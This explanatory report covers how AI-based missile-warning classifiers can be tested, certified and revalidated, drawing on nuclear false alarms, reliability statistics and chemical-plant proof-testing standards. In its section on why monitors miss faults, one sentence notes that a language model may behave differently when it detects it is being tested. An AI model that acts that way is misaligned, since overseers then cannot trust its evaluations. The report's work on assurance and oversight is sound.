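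The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. (Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before 90 removals, but GAO's annual figures suggest that 173 remained afterwards.) The department had cancelled or merged some of the removed programmes, and officials decided that others no longer needed oversight. Based on GAO's staff totals, the number of programmes per post rose from about three to nearly six, then fell to about four, though these ratios are rough because some posts are administrative.

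In his order, Hegseth described the functions to be cut as redundant and non-essential, and argued that they slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes, but found that they had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

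These staff members know the work best, but they also have an interest in a larger office. GAO did not count faults that had slipped through since the cuts. Some effects are easier to measure, such as the disruption of about two months in the office's access to test data caused by a halt to a support contract. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts were on the oversight list in February 2026, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff worried that the military services could use this faster route to avoid some tests.

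Outsiders now have less information to settle the argument. In August 2026, two Democratic members of Congress protested that DOT&E had removed its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The department said the removal was meant to strengthen operational security. POGO, a watchdog group, found that the annual reports were still on the site on 17 August and that only the links were gone. Removing the links makes the reports harder for the public to find but is unlikely to stop a foreign intelligence service from finding them.

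### Thirty days to field a new model

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 directs the department to arrange with AI companies to have their latest models in use within 30 days of public release. Its rationale is that moving too slowly is riskier than deploying imperfectly aligned models.

An old model can be less accurate or less secure than its replacement, and a long approval process for the replacement keeps the old model in use. Thirty days can be enough to run a large set of automated tests if testers have prepared them in advance, but it leaves little time to write tests for a new kind of fault or to watch how officers behave after weeks of relying on the model.

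The timetable mainly concerns general-purpose commercial models, which are generative AI. The AI test manual excludes generative AI, so the strategy calls for the fastest fielding of models that the manual gives no procedures for testing. The 30-day target would not apply to the infrared classifier, since no company releases one to the public, but it could apply to a language model that summarised warning reports for officers.

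### Nuclear certification

The Air Force follows a very different process when software could affect the release of a nuclear weapon. Its Instruction 63-125 requires it to certify aircraft, missiles, support equipment and software before anyone uses them with nuclear weapons. Design certification covers compatibility with the weapon, design safety, the safety rules for operating it and the technical manuals. Operational certification covers the unit's people, training and procedures, including the Personnel Reliability Program. The F-35A fighter completed design certification to carry the B61-12 bomb in October 2023, after about a decade of work.

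The safety analysis is based on four Defense Department standards for nuclear weapon systems. In brief, designers must prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, prevent deliberate arming or launch without proper orders, prevent inadvertent arming or launch, and keep the weapons secure.

Air Force Manual 91-119 applies these standards to software. For the most critical software, the Air Force requires an organisation independent of the developer to perform a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis. Analysts turn the standards into specific safety objectives and check whether the software could violate any of them. They also follow strict security procedures to prevent tampering with the software or the analysis.

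In a simplified example, one objective might be to send a release signal only after two crew members have consented. Analysts would find every instruction in the program that can send the signal, then trace every route to it. If any route skipped a consent check, the software would fail the analysis, even if thousands of test runs had never used that route. The analysts are looking for any possible violation, whereas an operational test measures how often the system works.

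A certification applies to a particular configuration. Before modifying a certified item, the programme office must assess how the change could affect its certification. If a software change could affect a critical function, the independent analysts must examine it again, and the Air Force must recertify the item before anyone uses it with nuclear weapons. Continuous authorization's practice of sending out new releases without individual approval does not apply to these items.

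The cross-check depends on code that analysts can read and trace. A neural network has no line of code for "both crew members have consented", just as it has no weights that avionics engineers can trace to requirements. No published Air Force procedure appears to explain how to perform the cross-check on learned weights. Designers could keep a network out of the release path and put conventional code between it and any critical function. Analysts could then show that no output from the network could arm or launch a weapon.

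That would still not examine how often a warning of attack is right, because the four standards are meant to prevent accidents, unauthorised use and theft. If a president ordered a launch because of a classifier's false alarm, the order would be authorised and the weapons could work as certified.

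## How can a warning classifier be recertified if the event it warns of never occurs?

The operator of a missile-warning classifier can count its false alarms but not its missed attacks, because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack. Drift tests that need no labels show only that the sensor recordings have changed, not whether the classifier would miss an attack. The operator has to estimate the miss rate from substitutes such as test launches and simulations.

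### What the false-alarm record contains

US command posts hold a "missile display conference" when a sensor picks up something that might be a missile. After a Senate investigation, Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that officers held 78 conferences in 1979 about possible threats to North America and 1,544 about other matters, such as harmless infrared signals. In the first half of 1980, they held 69 and 2,159, respectively.

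These counts are large enough to reveal a change. Possible threats rose from 6.5 a month to 11.5. If the rate had been constant, about 49 of the 147 conferences would have fallen in the last six months, give or take six, so 69 is very unlikely to be chance. But we can't identify the cause from the count alone, because either more Soviet test launches or a worse sensor would have raised it.

Serious alarms were much rarer. Only four in those 18 months led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior officers. One of these followed a real launch on 15 March 1980, when Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States. No alarm had ever led to the final stage, a conference that includes the President.

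### The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that runs missile warning, showed a mass Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, and the President's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers recognised the warning as false because the other warning systems showed no launches. This took NORAD three minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*.

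People often blame the false alarm on a training tape loaded by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because engineers were testing the computers with software that simulated an attack, and its data somehow reached the live display. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

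The next false warning came from a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message formatted like a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980 the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes, officers at all the command posts concluded the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The fault recurred three days later while NORAD was trying to reproduce it.

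In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported first one American missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons: a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, he didn't trust the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellite system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *The man who saved the world*.

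Only the 1983 error was a classification error, the kind that held-out recordings might have revealed. A perfect classifier would not have prevented the 1979 and 1980 errors, because the false data entered the system downstream of the sensors. Recertifying only the classifier would therefore leave out the part of the system that failed in two of these three cases.

New faults also keep turning up during operation. NORAD changed the format of its line checks, added software to check outgoing messages, and installed a display of what it was sending. Some years later, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that false events were still occurring.

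Some of the reasoning that exposed these false warnings could also lead officers to dismiss a real one. A real attack with five missiles would have failed Petrov's first test, and an unusual attack might not follow a "logical pattern". Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could have handled a real attack that began just after a burst of bad data, which can't be determined from three false alarms that were correctly rejected.

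A classifier might also hide signs that a warning is false. In 1980 officers could see that the numbers made no sense. If software had turned the same data into a single score of 0.93, they would have had less reason to suspect an error. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people normally don't know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they can't be certain those conclusions are correct. Officers therefore need to see the raw sensor data as well as the score.

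### How many launches would prove a low miss rate?

Suppose an official requires a classifier to miss fewer than 1 launch in 1,000. Testers show it n launches, and it catches them all. If its true miss rate is p and the launches are independent, the chance of this perfect result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect result would have only a 5 percent chance:

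(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A perfect result on 100 launches therefore shows only that the miss rate is probably below 3 percent. Showing that it is probably below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 launches with no misses, about 4,700 with one miss, or about 6,300 with two. At the 20 short-burn launches a year assumed earlier, 3,000 launches would take 150 years.

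The launches also have to be realistic and independent. If 3,000 recordings show only 60 different launches, it is safest to count 60 trials, which makes the bound 5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Ten missiles fired from one site on one clear night aren't ten independent trials either, since they share the weather, the viewing angle and perhaps the motor. Salako and Zhao (2022) study what testers can still claim when results may be correlated in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*.

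Correlation between misses also matters in an attack. A classifier that missed each missile independently with a 3 percent chance would almost certainly notice an attack with 100 of them. But if it had never seen that type of motor, it might miss all 100. The official should worry most about causes of failure that many missiles share, and can learn little about those from many similar test launches.

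The same rule applies to false alarms over time. If a system runs for T years without a false attack warning, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly rate is 3 ÷ T. Ten clean years show that the rate is probably below 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. Showing that it is below one a century would take 300 clean years. Counting hot spots instead of years doesn't tighten the bound. If the satellite detects a million hot spots a year, ten clean years give a bound of 3 in 10 million per hot spot, which is again 0.3 a year.

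### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli explain why this problem is hard to solve. They consider an aircraft computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which gives it an average time to failure of ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

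Fixing faults during the tests doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experimental program whose failure rate fell as programmers removed bugs. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The large faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, for a real command-and-control system, increasing total testing time almost twelvefold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold.

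Littlewood and Strigini also offer a simple rule for someone with no other information about a program. If it has run for a given time without failing, it has an even chance of running at least that long again without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore gives even odds for the next thousand, but comes nowhere near supporting a claim about the next billion. They also considered other evidence, such as a developer's good record, mathematical proofs or several independently written versions. Each helps, but not enough to show that a program meets the most demanding reliability targets.

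A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is far less demanding than the aircraft requirement. The difficulty in testing for it is finding enough recorded launches, since the tests themselves are quick. A computer that needs a tenth of a second per recording could score 3,000 of them in five minutes. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can establish very high reliability for a system that rarely has to act, if they can test it much faster than real time and check each answer.

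False attack warnings are the harder case, because the classifier makes decisions all day. Suppose an official wanted no more than one false warning in 10,000 years. That is about one in 90 million hours, which is in the range Butler and Finelli call ultrareliable. Under the rule above, the classifier would need to run for 30,000 years without one. No test or service record can support such a claim for the classifier alone, so the official has to rely on a second source, such as radar, that is unlikely to be wrong at the same time. Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming that separately written programs fail independently, since they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. The assumption is safer for a satellite and a radar, because one detects heat and the other detects solid objects, but the events of 1980 show that a shared communications link can undermine it.

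### How much credit can a new version take from the old one?

Most operators could not restart the count after every update, so they will want to use the previous version's record. Bayesian inference is the natural method. An assessor starts with a prior distribution, a description of how likely each possible miss rate seems before testing, and updates it with the test results. But assessors rarely have grounds for a complete distribution, and the choice of prior can determine the conclusion.

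Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the miss rate is at most 1 in 1,000". The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the worst result.

Here the worst case puts 90 percent of the belief at exactly 1 in 1,000 and the other 10 percent at some higher miss rate, z. After n launches without a miss, the expected miss rate is

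(0.9 × 0.001 × 0.999^n + 0.1 × z × (1 − z)^n) ÷ (0.9 × 0.999^n + 0.1 × (1 − z)^n)

and the method picks the z that makes this largest. A very high z does little harm after many successes, because such a bad classifier would almost certainly have missed something. Before any tests, the worst z is 1 and the expected miss rate is 10.1 percent. After 100 successes the worst z is about 1.1 percent, and the expected miss rate drops to 0.14 percent.

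That figure is lower than the 3 percent bound for the same 100 launches, partly because it is an average and the bound is a 95 percent limit. Most of the improvement, however, comes from the assessor's initial 90 percent, so an assessor who can't justify that number has gained nothing.

When a new version replaces a classifier, the assessor must judge how good the old version was and how likely the new one is to be no worse. Suppose the assessor is 99 percent sure that the old version missed at most 1 in 1,000 events. The table gives the new version's worst-case expected miss rate, based on Littlewood and colleagues' results.

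| Tests passed by the new version, with no failures | 90% sure it is no worse | 99% sure | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.100% |

A few successes greatly lower the estimated failure rate if the assessor already has strong grounds for confidence. But even after 10,000 successes, the estimate never falls below 0.1 percent, the limit claimed for the old version, unless the assessor also claims some chance that the old version was perfect. That claim might be reasonable for a simple shutdown program in a power station, but not for a classifier of noisy infrared images.

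Littlewood and colleagues also show that using the old version's full distribution as the starting point for the new one is optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, because the new version may be better only where the old one was bad. In one of their examples, the cautious estimate after 10,000 successes is 0.0138 percent, while starting from the old distribution gives about 0.0083 percent.

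The belief that a retrained classifier is "no worse" than the old one is hard to support. Retraining can change any answer, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component probably can't support a reliability claim about a new one, because nobody can explain the models well enough. Comparing the two versions case by case on old launches would provide some support, but only for similar launches. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes as preliminary the use of conservative inference on binary classifiers, which choose between two answers.

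The same mathematics applies when the system stays the same but its conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. Difficult situations make up 14 percent of the first period and 9 percent of the second, so the assessor is 90 percent sure that the new conditions are no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 scenarios without a failure in the old conditions count as about 120 in the new ones, and adding more old evidence eventually makes almost no difference.

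An exchange rate of roughly eight to one is useful when new trials are expensive. An operator might claim something similar for a frozen classifier that moves to a better satellite, but the claim would be much harder to make after another country had modernised its missiles, perhaps to make them harder to detect. Littlewood and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, whose designers reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4 because they wrongly believed the new rocket would put no more strain on it.

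### Test launches and space launches

A real launch tests the whole chain, from the plume and the atmosphere to the sensor and the classifier. The Soviet exercise of March 1980 even tested the officers' response. But most test launches involve one missile at a time, from a known site and often with advance notice. So they don't test the system against a mass attack, a submarine firing from an unexpected place, or any countermeasures that a country saves for war.

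Space launches provide more test cases, but most space rockets burn longer than a missile and many are larger. A perfect record on 3,000 space launches would therefore be very little evidence of how well the classifier detects short-burn missiles.

Launch recordings become outdated when a country retires the missiles in them or when a new sensor records the same plume differently. This limits how many useful recordings an operator can accumulate. If recordings stay relevant for ten years and 20 suitable launches occur each year, the test set never exceeds 200, and the bound can't fall below 1.5 percent.

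### Injected signals

Engineers can also insert a recorded launch into the live data stream and see whether the system issues a warning. This tests the software, the communications and the displays, and the officers too if they don't know about it in advance. It doesn't test the sensor, because the recording enters the stream after that point. A sensor with a dirty lens could miss every real launch while the system passed all of these tests.

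After the 1979 false warning showed the danger of testing on the live system, NORAD moved its software testing to a separate $16 million facility with equivalent computers, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). This made testing safer but less complete, because a test on a different machine can't detect a worn-out chip in the live system.

An operator can reduce the risk of sending out a false warning by marking every injected signal and having the last computer before the outside lines block anything with the mark. The test then doesn't cover those lines, so the operator has to check them separately with messages that nobody could mistake for a warning. Officers who learn to expect tests may also start to treat real warnings as tests. Injected signals become outdated for the same reasons as old recordings, and when an update changes the data format or where the signal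 enters the system.

### Simulation and rare-event sampling

A simulator calculates what the sensor would record if a given missile flew through given weather. It can simulate mass attacks and untested missiles, and run any number of trials. But 3,000 simulated successes bound only the miss rate in the simulator. If the real miss rate might be two percentage points higher because the simulated plumes are too clean, no amount of simulation can show that the real rate is below 2 percent.

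Engineers can estimate how much the classifier's results differ between simulated and real launches by simulating launches the satellite has recorded and running the classifier on both versions. The precision of this estimate depends on the number of recorded launches, so simulation can supplement scarce real data but doesn't replace it.

Simulation is most useful for rare combinations of conditions. Suppose 1 percent of launches are short burns under thick cloud, and the classifier misses 5 percent of those and none of the others. Its overall miss rate is 0.05 percent. A random sample of 3,000 simulated launches would include about 30 difficult ones and produce one or two misses, too few for a good estimate. If testers make all 3,000 difficult, they should see about 150 misses. They can then multiply the measured 5 percent by the 1 percent share to get the overall rate. This technique, called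 importance sampling, works only if testers know which cases are difficult and how common they are. It also makes them less likely to find an unsuspected weakness in the "easy" cases.

A simulator becomes outdated when the intelligence it was built on does. It may also keep modelling the sensor as it was at launch, while the real sensor slowly loses pixels.

### Red teams

A red team plays the opponent and looks for an attack the classifier would miss, perhaps by launching beside a large wildfire or using a motor with a cooler plume. One success proves that a weakness exists. Failed attempts are hard to interpret because the team doesn't choose its attacks at random. The 3 ÷ n rule therefore doesn't apply, and 50 failures may reflect the team's limits more than the classifier's reliability.

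Red-team scenarios quickly lose their value as tests once engineers have seen them. If the engineers add the wildfire scenario to the training data, the next version of the classifier will probably pass it, even if it would still fail a slightly different scenario. A new team with no access to the old scenarios would provide better evidence.

### What an official could certify

An official can combine tests of each part of the path from missile to officer, since no single substitute for a real launch covers the whole path. Suppose there are four steps: the sensor records the plume, the classifier flags it, the network delivers the warning, and the officers recognise the warning as real. The chance of missing a launch is at most the sum of each step's chance of failure.

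To show with 95 percent confidence that the total is below 1 percent, the official could require each step to be below 0.25 percent with 98.75 percent confidence. That takes about 1,750 trials per step without a failure, compared with 300 for a complete test. The larger number may be easier to reach for some steps. Engineers can send 1,750 test messages in a day, but nobody can run 1,750 realistic exercises with the same officers. The official would therefore have to accept a weaker limit for the officers' step and set a stricter one for the network.

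The certificate should therefore list the false-alarm rate observed in service separately from the miss rates, and give a miss rate only for the kinds of launch that testers have actually tried. For a mass attack, or a missile that no satellite has recorded, it should label any estimate as simulated or state that none exists. Officers need this information most when the classifier reports nothing, because the lack of a warning is weak evidence that no such attack is under way.

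## Why does periodic full revalidation remain necessary?

Monitors detect only some of a deployed model's faults, and without a scheduled full test the rest can last until the model is retired. Engineers who design safety equipment for chemical plants face the same problem, and their formula for how much protection a plant loses to hidden faults can also help compare ways of checking a model.

### Automatic diagnostics and scheduled proof tests

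Suppose a chemical plant has a system that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Like a missile-warning classifier, it spends nearly all its time waiting, so a fault that would stop it from working can go unnoticed until the pressure rises. Under the international standard IEC 61508, engineers look for such faults with diagnostics, which are automatic checks that run while the system is in use, such as comparing the readings of two sensors. They also run periodic proof tests to find faults that the diagnostics missed.

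Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* defines diagnostic coverage as the share of dangerous failures that diagnostics detect. A failure is dangerous if it could stop the system from responding to high pressure.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a guide from an industry group, gives the standard's formula for a system with no backup, which simplifies to

PFD_avg = λ_DU × (T₁/2 + MRT) + λ_DD × MTTR

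- PFD_avg is the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system won't work if the pressure rises at a random moment.
- λ_DU is the rate of dangerous failures that diagnostics don't detect, and λ_DD is the rate of those they do.
- T₁ is the time between proof tests. A failure is equally likely to occur at any point between two tests, so an undetected one waits T₁/2 for the next test on average, as Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*.
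- MRT is the mean repair time once a proof test has found the failure.
- MTTR is the mean time to restoration, which covers both detecting a failure through diagnostics and repairing it.

Each term in the sum multiplies how often failures occur by how long they last, so the total is roughly the share of time the system can't do its job.

In one of the Association's examples, a pressure sensor has 0.8 detected and 0.5 undetected dangerous failures per million hours, so its diagnostic coverage is 62 percent. With a yearly proof test and eight-hour repairs, a single sensor's average probability of failure on demand (PFD_avg) is 0.0022, or about one in 450. Undetected failures account for 99.7 percent of that probability because they last about six months on average, compared with eight hours for detected failures.

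Running the automatic checks more often hardly helps. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, illustrates this with invented figures. A valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year, and the plant shuts down for a full test every four years, which gives an average probability of failure on demand (PFD_avg) of 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, which finds a little over half of the failures, reduces this to 0.015. But even an hourly partial test could not reduce it below 0.014, because the failures it misses go undetected for two years on average, until the next full test.

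### How long a model's faults would last

The same reasoning applies to a classifier that stays in service for 20 years. A fault here means anything that makes it perform below its approved standard, such as a failing sensor or a new missile it can't recognise. Suppose faults are equally likely to arise at any time. Monitors detect a share c of them, and engineers correct those within 0.05 years, or about 18 days. The average fault then lasts

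c × 0.05 + (1 − c) × W

years, where W is the average wait for a fault that the monitors miss. With monitoring alone, such a fault lasts until the classifier retires, so W is 10 years. If the operator also revalidates every five years and finds every remaining fault, W is 2.5.

| Share of faults that monitors detect | Monitoring alone | Revalidation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.05 years | 2.5 years | 0.3 years |
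| 50% | 5.0 years | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |

Monitoring alone does better than revalidation alone only if coverage is above about 75 percent. Even at 90 percent coverage, adding revalidation shortens the average fault by more than two-thirds. Without revalidation, instant detection would shorten it only from 1.05 years to 1.0.

The average also doesn't show how widely faults vary in duration. With 90 percent coverage and no revalidation, nine in ten faults end within weeks, and the rest last a decade on average. If one fault arises every 20 years, the classifier is faulty about 5 percent of the time with monitoring alone and 1.5 percent with monitoring and revalidation together.

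In practice, revalidation would not find every fault. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists reasons proof tests miss faults. For example, testing would destroy some parts, engineers can't test others while the plant is running, and some kinds of failure have no direct test. The Association found that allowing for imperfect tests in its full example raised the chance of failure from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 300.

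The classifier's testers have a similar problem, since they have no recording of a real attack. If each revalidation misses the same fifth of the remaining faults, the averages in the last column of the table rise to about 0.45 and 2.0 years. Bell and Main (2012) warn in *Proof Testing … the Challenges* that a plant may miss its safety target if its designers assumed perfect tests and the operators can't carry them out.

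### Where the analogy strains

A sensor breaks at a particular moment, so the time since its last test matters. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause, such as a design error, and recur under the same conditions. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* therefore models a program as having the same chance of failing on every demand, however long it has been in service. On that view, repeating the same test on unchanged software achieves nothing.

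The chance of failure stays constant only if the demands stay similar, though. A frozen classifier becomes more likely to miss a launch if another country replaces its missiles. For a model, the interval T₁ therefore measures how long the outside world has been changing since the last test, and revalidation needs new recordings to show how those changes affect the model's performance.

Those changes won't come at a steady rate. A country may introduce three new missiles in two years and none in the next ten. Engineers can't measure how often a classifier with one operator fails the way they do for pressure sensors, by watching thousands of them. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that methods based on random hardware failures suit machine learning even less than ordinary software, and don't uncover the design problems that cause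 systematic failures. The table is therefore useful for comparing ways to check a model, but an official shouldn't copy its figures onto a certificate.

Another difference is that an unnecessary shutdown of a chemical plant counts as a "safe" failure, however expensive it is, whereas a false warning of nuclear attack is dangerous. The designers therefore can't simply make the classifier err towards raising the alarm.

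The monitors' coverage is also unknown. Engineers can list the ways a valve fails and check which ones a test detects, but nobody has such a list for a neural network. The operator can only estimate coverage from the faults it finds. Suppose monitors find six faults and revalidation finds another four. The estimated coverage is 60 percent, but with only ten faults, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 88 percent. The estimate is also too high if monitors and revalidation both missed some of the same faults.

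Apart from faults discovered by accident, an operator that never revalidated would know only about those its monitors had found, so the monitors would appear to have found everything.

The next edition of IEC 61508 won't solve this. Voting on it closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. The new edition clarifies how the scope covers AI, but it limits the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers engineers to outside guidance. It also adds requirements for diagnostic functions (Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

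### Why monitors miss faults

Engineers can write a specific check only for a fault they have thought of. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), conventional safety monitors check properties that experts defined in advance through safety analysis. Such properties are hard to state for a neural network, because engineers can learn little about the whole system's safety from a rule about the network's internal values. A general test for unusual inputs covers more, but it can't detect a missile whose plume looks like an ordinary wildfire.

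A monitor can miss slow drift even in the quantity it measures. Suppose software compares each week's average background brightness with the average for the previous 12 weeks, and alerts engineers if they differ by 5 percent. If brightness rises by 0.3 percent a week, the difference stays at about 2 percent and never triggers an alert, yet after a year the background is 17 percent brighter. A baseline fixed at approval would reveal the change, but it might also set off an alarm every winter, which would tempt engineers to keep updating the baseline.

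Monitors also become less reliable over time. A software update may change a log's format so that a monitor stops receiving data and raises no alerts, just as it would if nothing were wrong. Alert fatigue also lowers coverage, because engineers may ignore monitors or switch them off after frequent false alarms, as Singh notes.

Monitoring produces no data on conditions that have not occurred. If no country has launched a missile from a certain region since the satellite went into service, monitoring has not tested whether the classifier can detect a launch there. Participants in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe mentioned the "streetlight effect", in which people search where data are easy to get. For a warning classifier, this could mean monitoring false alarms closely and neglecting misses.

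The standard can become outdated. Suppose an official approved the classifier to issue a warning within 60 seconds, but another country then deploys faster missiles and officers need the warning within 30. The classifier could now be too slow even if every monitored figure stayed within its limits. Someone has to compare the requirement with the current threat, and a scheduled review gives them a reason to do it.

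Routine test questions can also mislead if a language model behaves differently when it detects a test, as Rao and colleagues note.

### The case against a fixed schedule

Scheduled review is expensive. The Defense Department said it couldn't afford to both reinvestigate cleared people and vet them continuously, so the main scheduled step left for them is a questionnaire every five years. Full examinations also create backlogs, which can stretch a five-year interval to six or seven years.

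Even a review done on time is soon out of date. If a model passes in January and develops a fault in February that no monitor can detect, it keeps running with a valid certificate until the next review, almost five years later.

Revalidation could also become a formality if the same team ran nearly the same tests each time and expected a pass. In *R-BED*, a proposal for connecting AI test results to approval decisions, Srivastava (2026) gives the example of an approval step "that reviewers treat as a formality". *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) adds that fixed test sets age, partly because test questions can end up in a model's training data.

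*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) also accepts that evidence decays, but argues that organisations should tie the pace of recertification to how fast evidence decays in their field, "not to calendar convention". A fixed interval wastes effort when the evidence about a model decays slowly, and leaves the model unchecked for too long when the evidence decays quickly.

The money for revalidation could instead go into better monitors. Using the earlier figures, if that money raised coverage from 50 to 90 percent, monitoring alone would cut the average fault's duration to 1.05 years, compared with 1.3 years from keeping the weaker monitors and adding revalidation.

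These are good reasons not to rely on revalidation alone, and not to choose five years just because it is a round number. They don't justify abandoning revalidation, because an operator needs full tests to find out whether better monitors catch 90 percent of faults. An operator with few labelled launches also can't estimate decay well without repeating the tests.

Two other recent proposals combine schedules with continuous checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends periodic deep assessments for things that change slowly, such as a developer's governance and security, and continuous automated monitoring for things that change fast, such as a model's configuration. Speed is a sensible criterion, but an operator should also ask whether a monitor could detect the change. A foreign missile programme may develop slowly and still produce nothing a monitor could detect until the first launch.

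*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws on the history of aviation certification, favors event-based triggers for systems that keep adapting. But it also recommends that each AI governance document include a time limit that applies "regardless of events". The time limit protects against events that nobody noticed or thought to list.

### Choosing the interval

AI models have no accepted revalidation interval. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how often they should re-evaluate, and *Beyond Component Testing* says nobody has yet worked out when to revalidate AI agents after changes to their memory, tools or workflows.

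Chemical plants don't use one interval for everything. Under IEC 61511, the related standard for process industries, operators have to calculate how often to run proof tests from the probability of failure, according to Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*. An operator of a model can do something similar by first deciding how long the average fault may last. If that limit is D years, rearranging the earlier formula gives a revalidation interval of

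T = 2 × (D − 0.05c) ÷ (1 − c)

With a limit of 0.3 years, the operator should revalidate every 5.1 years if monitors catch 90 percent of faults, every 2.1 years if they catch 75 percent, and every 1.1 years if they catch half. Since coverage is uncertain, it makes sense to start with a short interval and lengthen it if revalidation keeps finding no faults.

The operator should lengthen the interval between full revalidations slowly. Three clean yearly revalidations show only that hidden faults probably arise less than about once a year, and even this holds only if the tests would have found them.

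HSE also offers plants a rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below one. The aim is for testing to reveal each fault before a real emergency occurs. The rule helps little with missile warning, because nobody knows the yearly chance of a nuclear attack, and a very low estimate would permit almost any interval. Officials should therefore base the interval mainly on how bad a missed attack or false warning would be.

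Basing intervals on risk can also save money. If an organisation has 100 models, ten of them critical, revalidating them all every five years means 20 revalidations a year. Revalidating the critical ones every two years and the others every ten takes only 14, and the most dangerous faults go at most two years before the next revalidation instead of five. Srivastava's untested proposal would save effort by giving each piece of evidence its own expiry date and cancelling only the evidence that a change affects. Engineers would still need to test the whole system at some point, because parts that pass their own tests can still fail when combined.

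### Random selection and independent testers

A team that knows the date of its next examination can prepare for it, for example by restoring a neglected monitor a week before. An organisation with many models can prevent this by also fully testing a random sample each year, including models that have never triggered an alert. If 20 of its 100 models have hidden faults, a random sample of ten has about a 90 percent chance of including at least one faulty model.

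With a single classifier, the operator can vary the date. Choosing it at random between four and six years after the last revalidation, rather than fixing it at five, raises the average time a hidden fault waits for the next one only from 2.5 to 2.53 years. Complete randomness would be a mistake, because if revalidation were equally likely to begin on any day, with an average interval of five years, some gaps would be very long and the average wait would double to five years.

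Who tests a model matters as much as when it is tested. Engineers who built the model may test only for the faults they anticipated, and their manager may not want to withdraw it. The new edition of IEC 61508 introduces independence requirements for the people who carry out safety assurance. Srivastava proposes rating the independence of each piece of evidence on a four-level scale, so an official could see whether a claim relied on the developer's word.

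Independent testers should examine the monitors as well as the model. They could insert faults, such as dead pixels, a stalled data feed or a gradually brightening background, into a copy of the system and count how many trigger alerts. If the monitors caught 24 of 30 faults, their measured coverage would be 80 percent. Real coverage would probably be lower, since testers can insert only faults they have imagined, but engineers would learn from the six misses what to fix.

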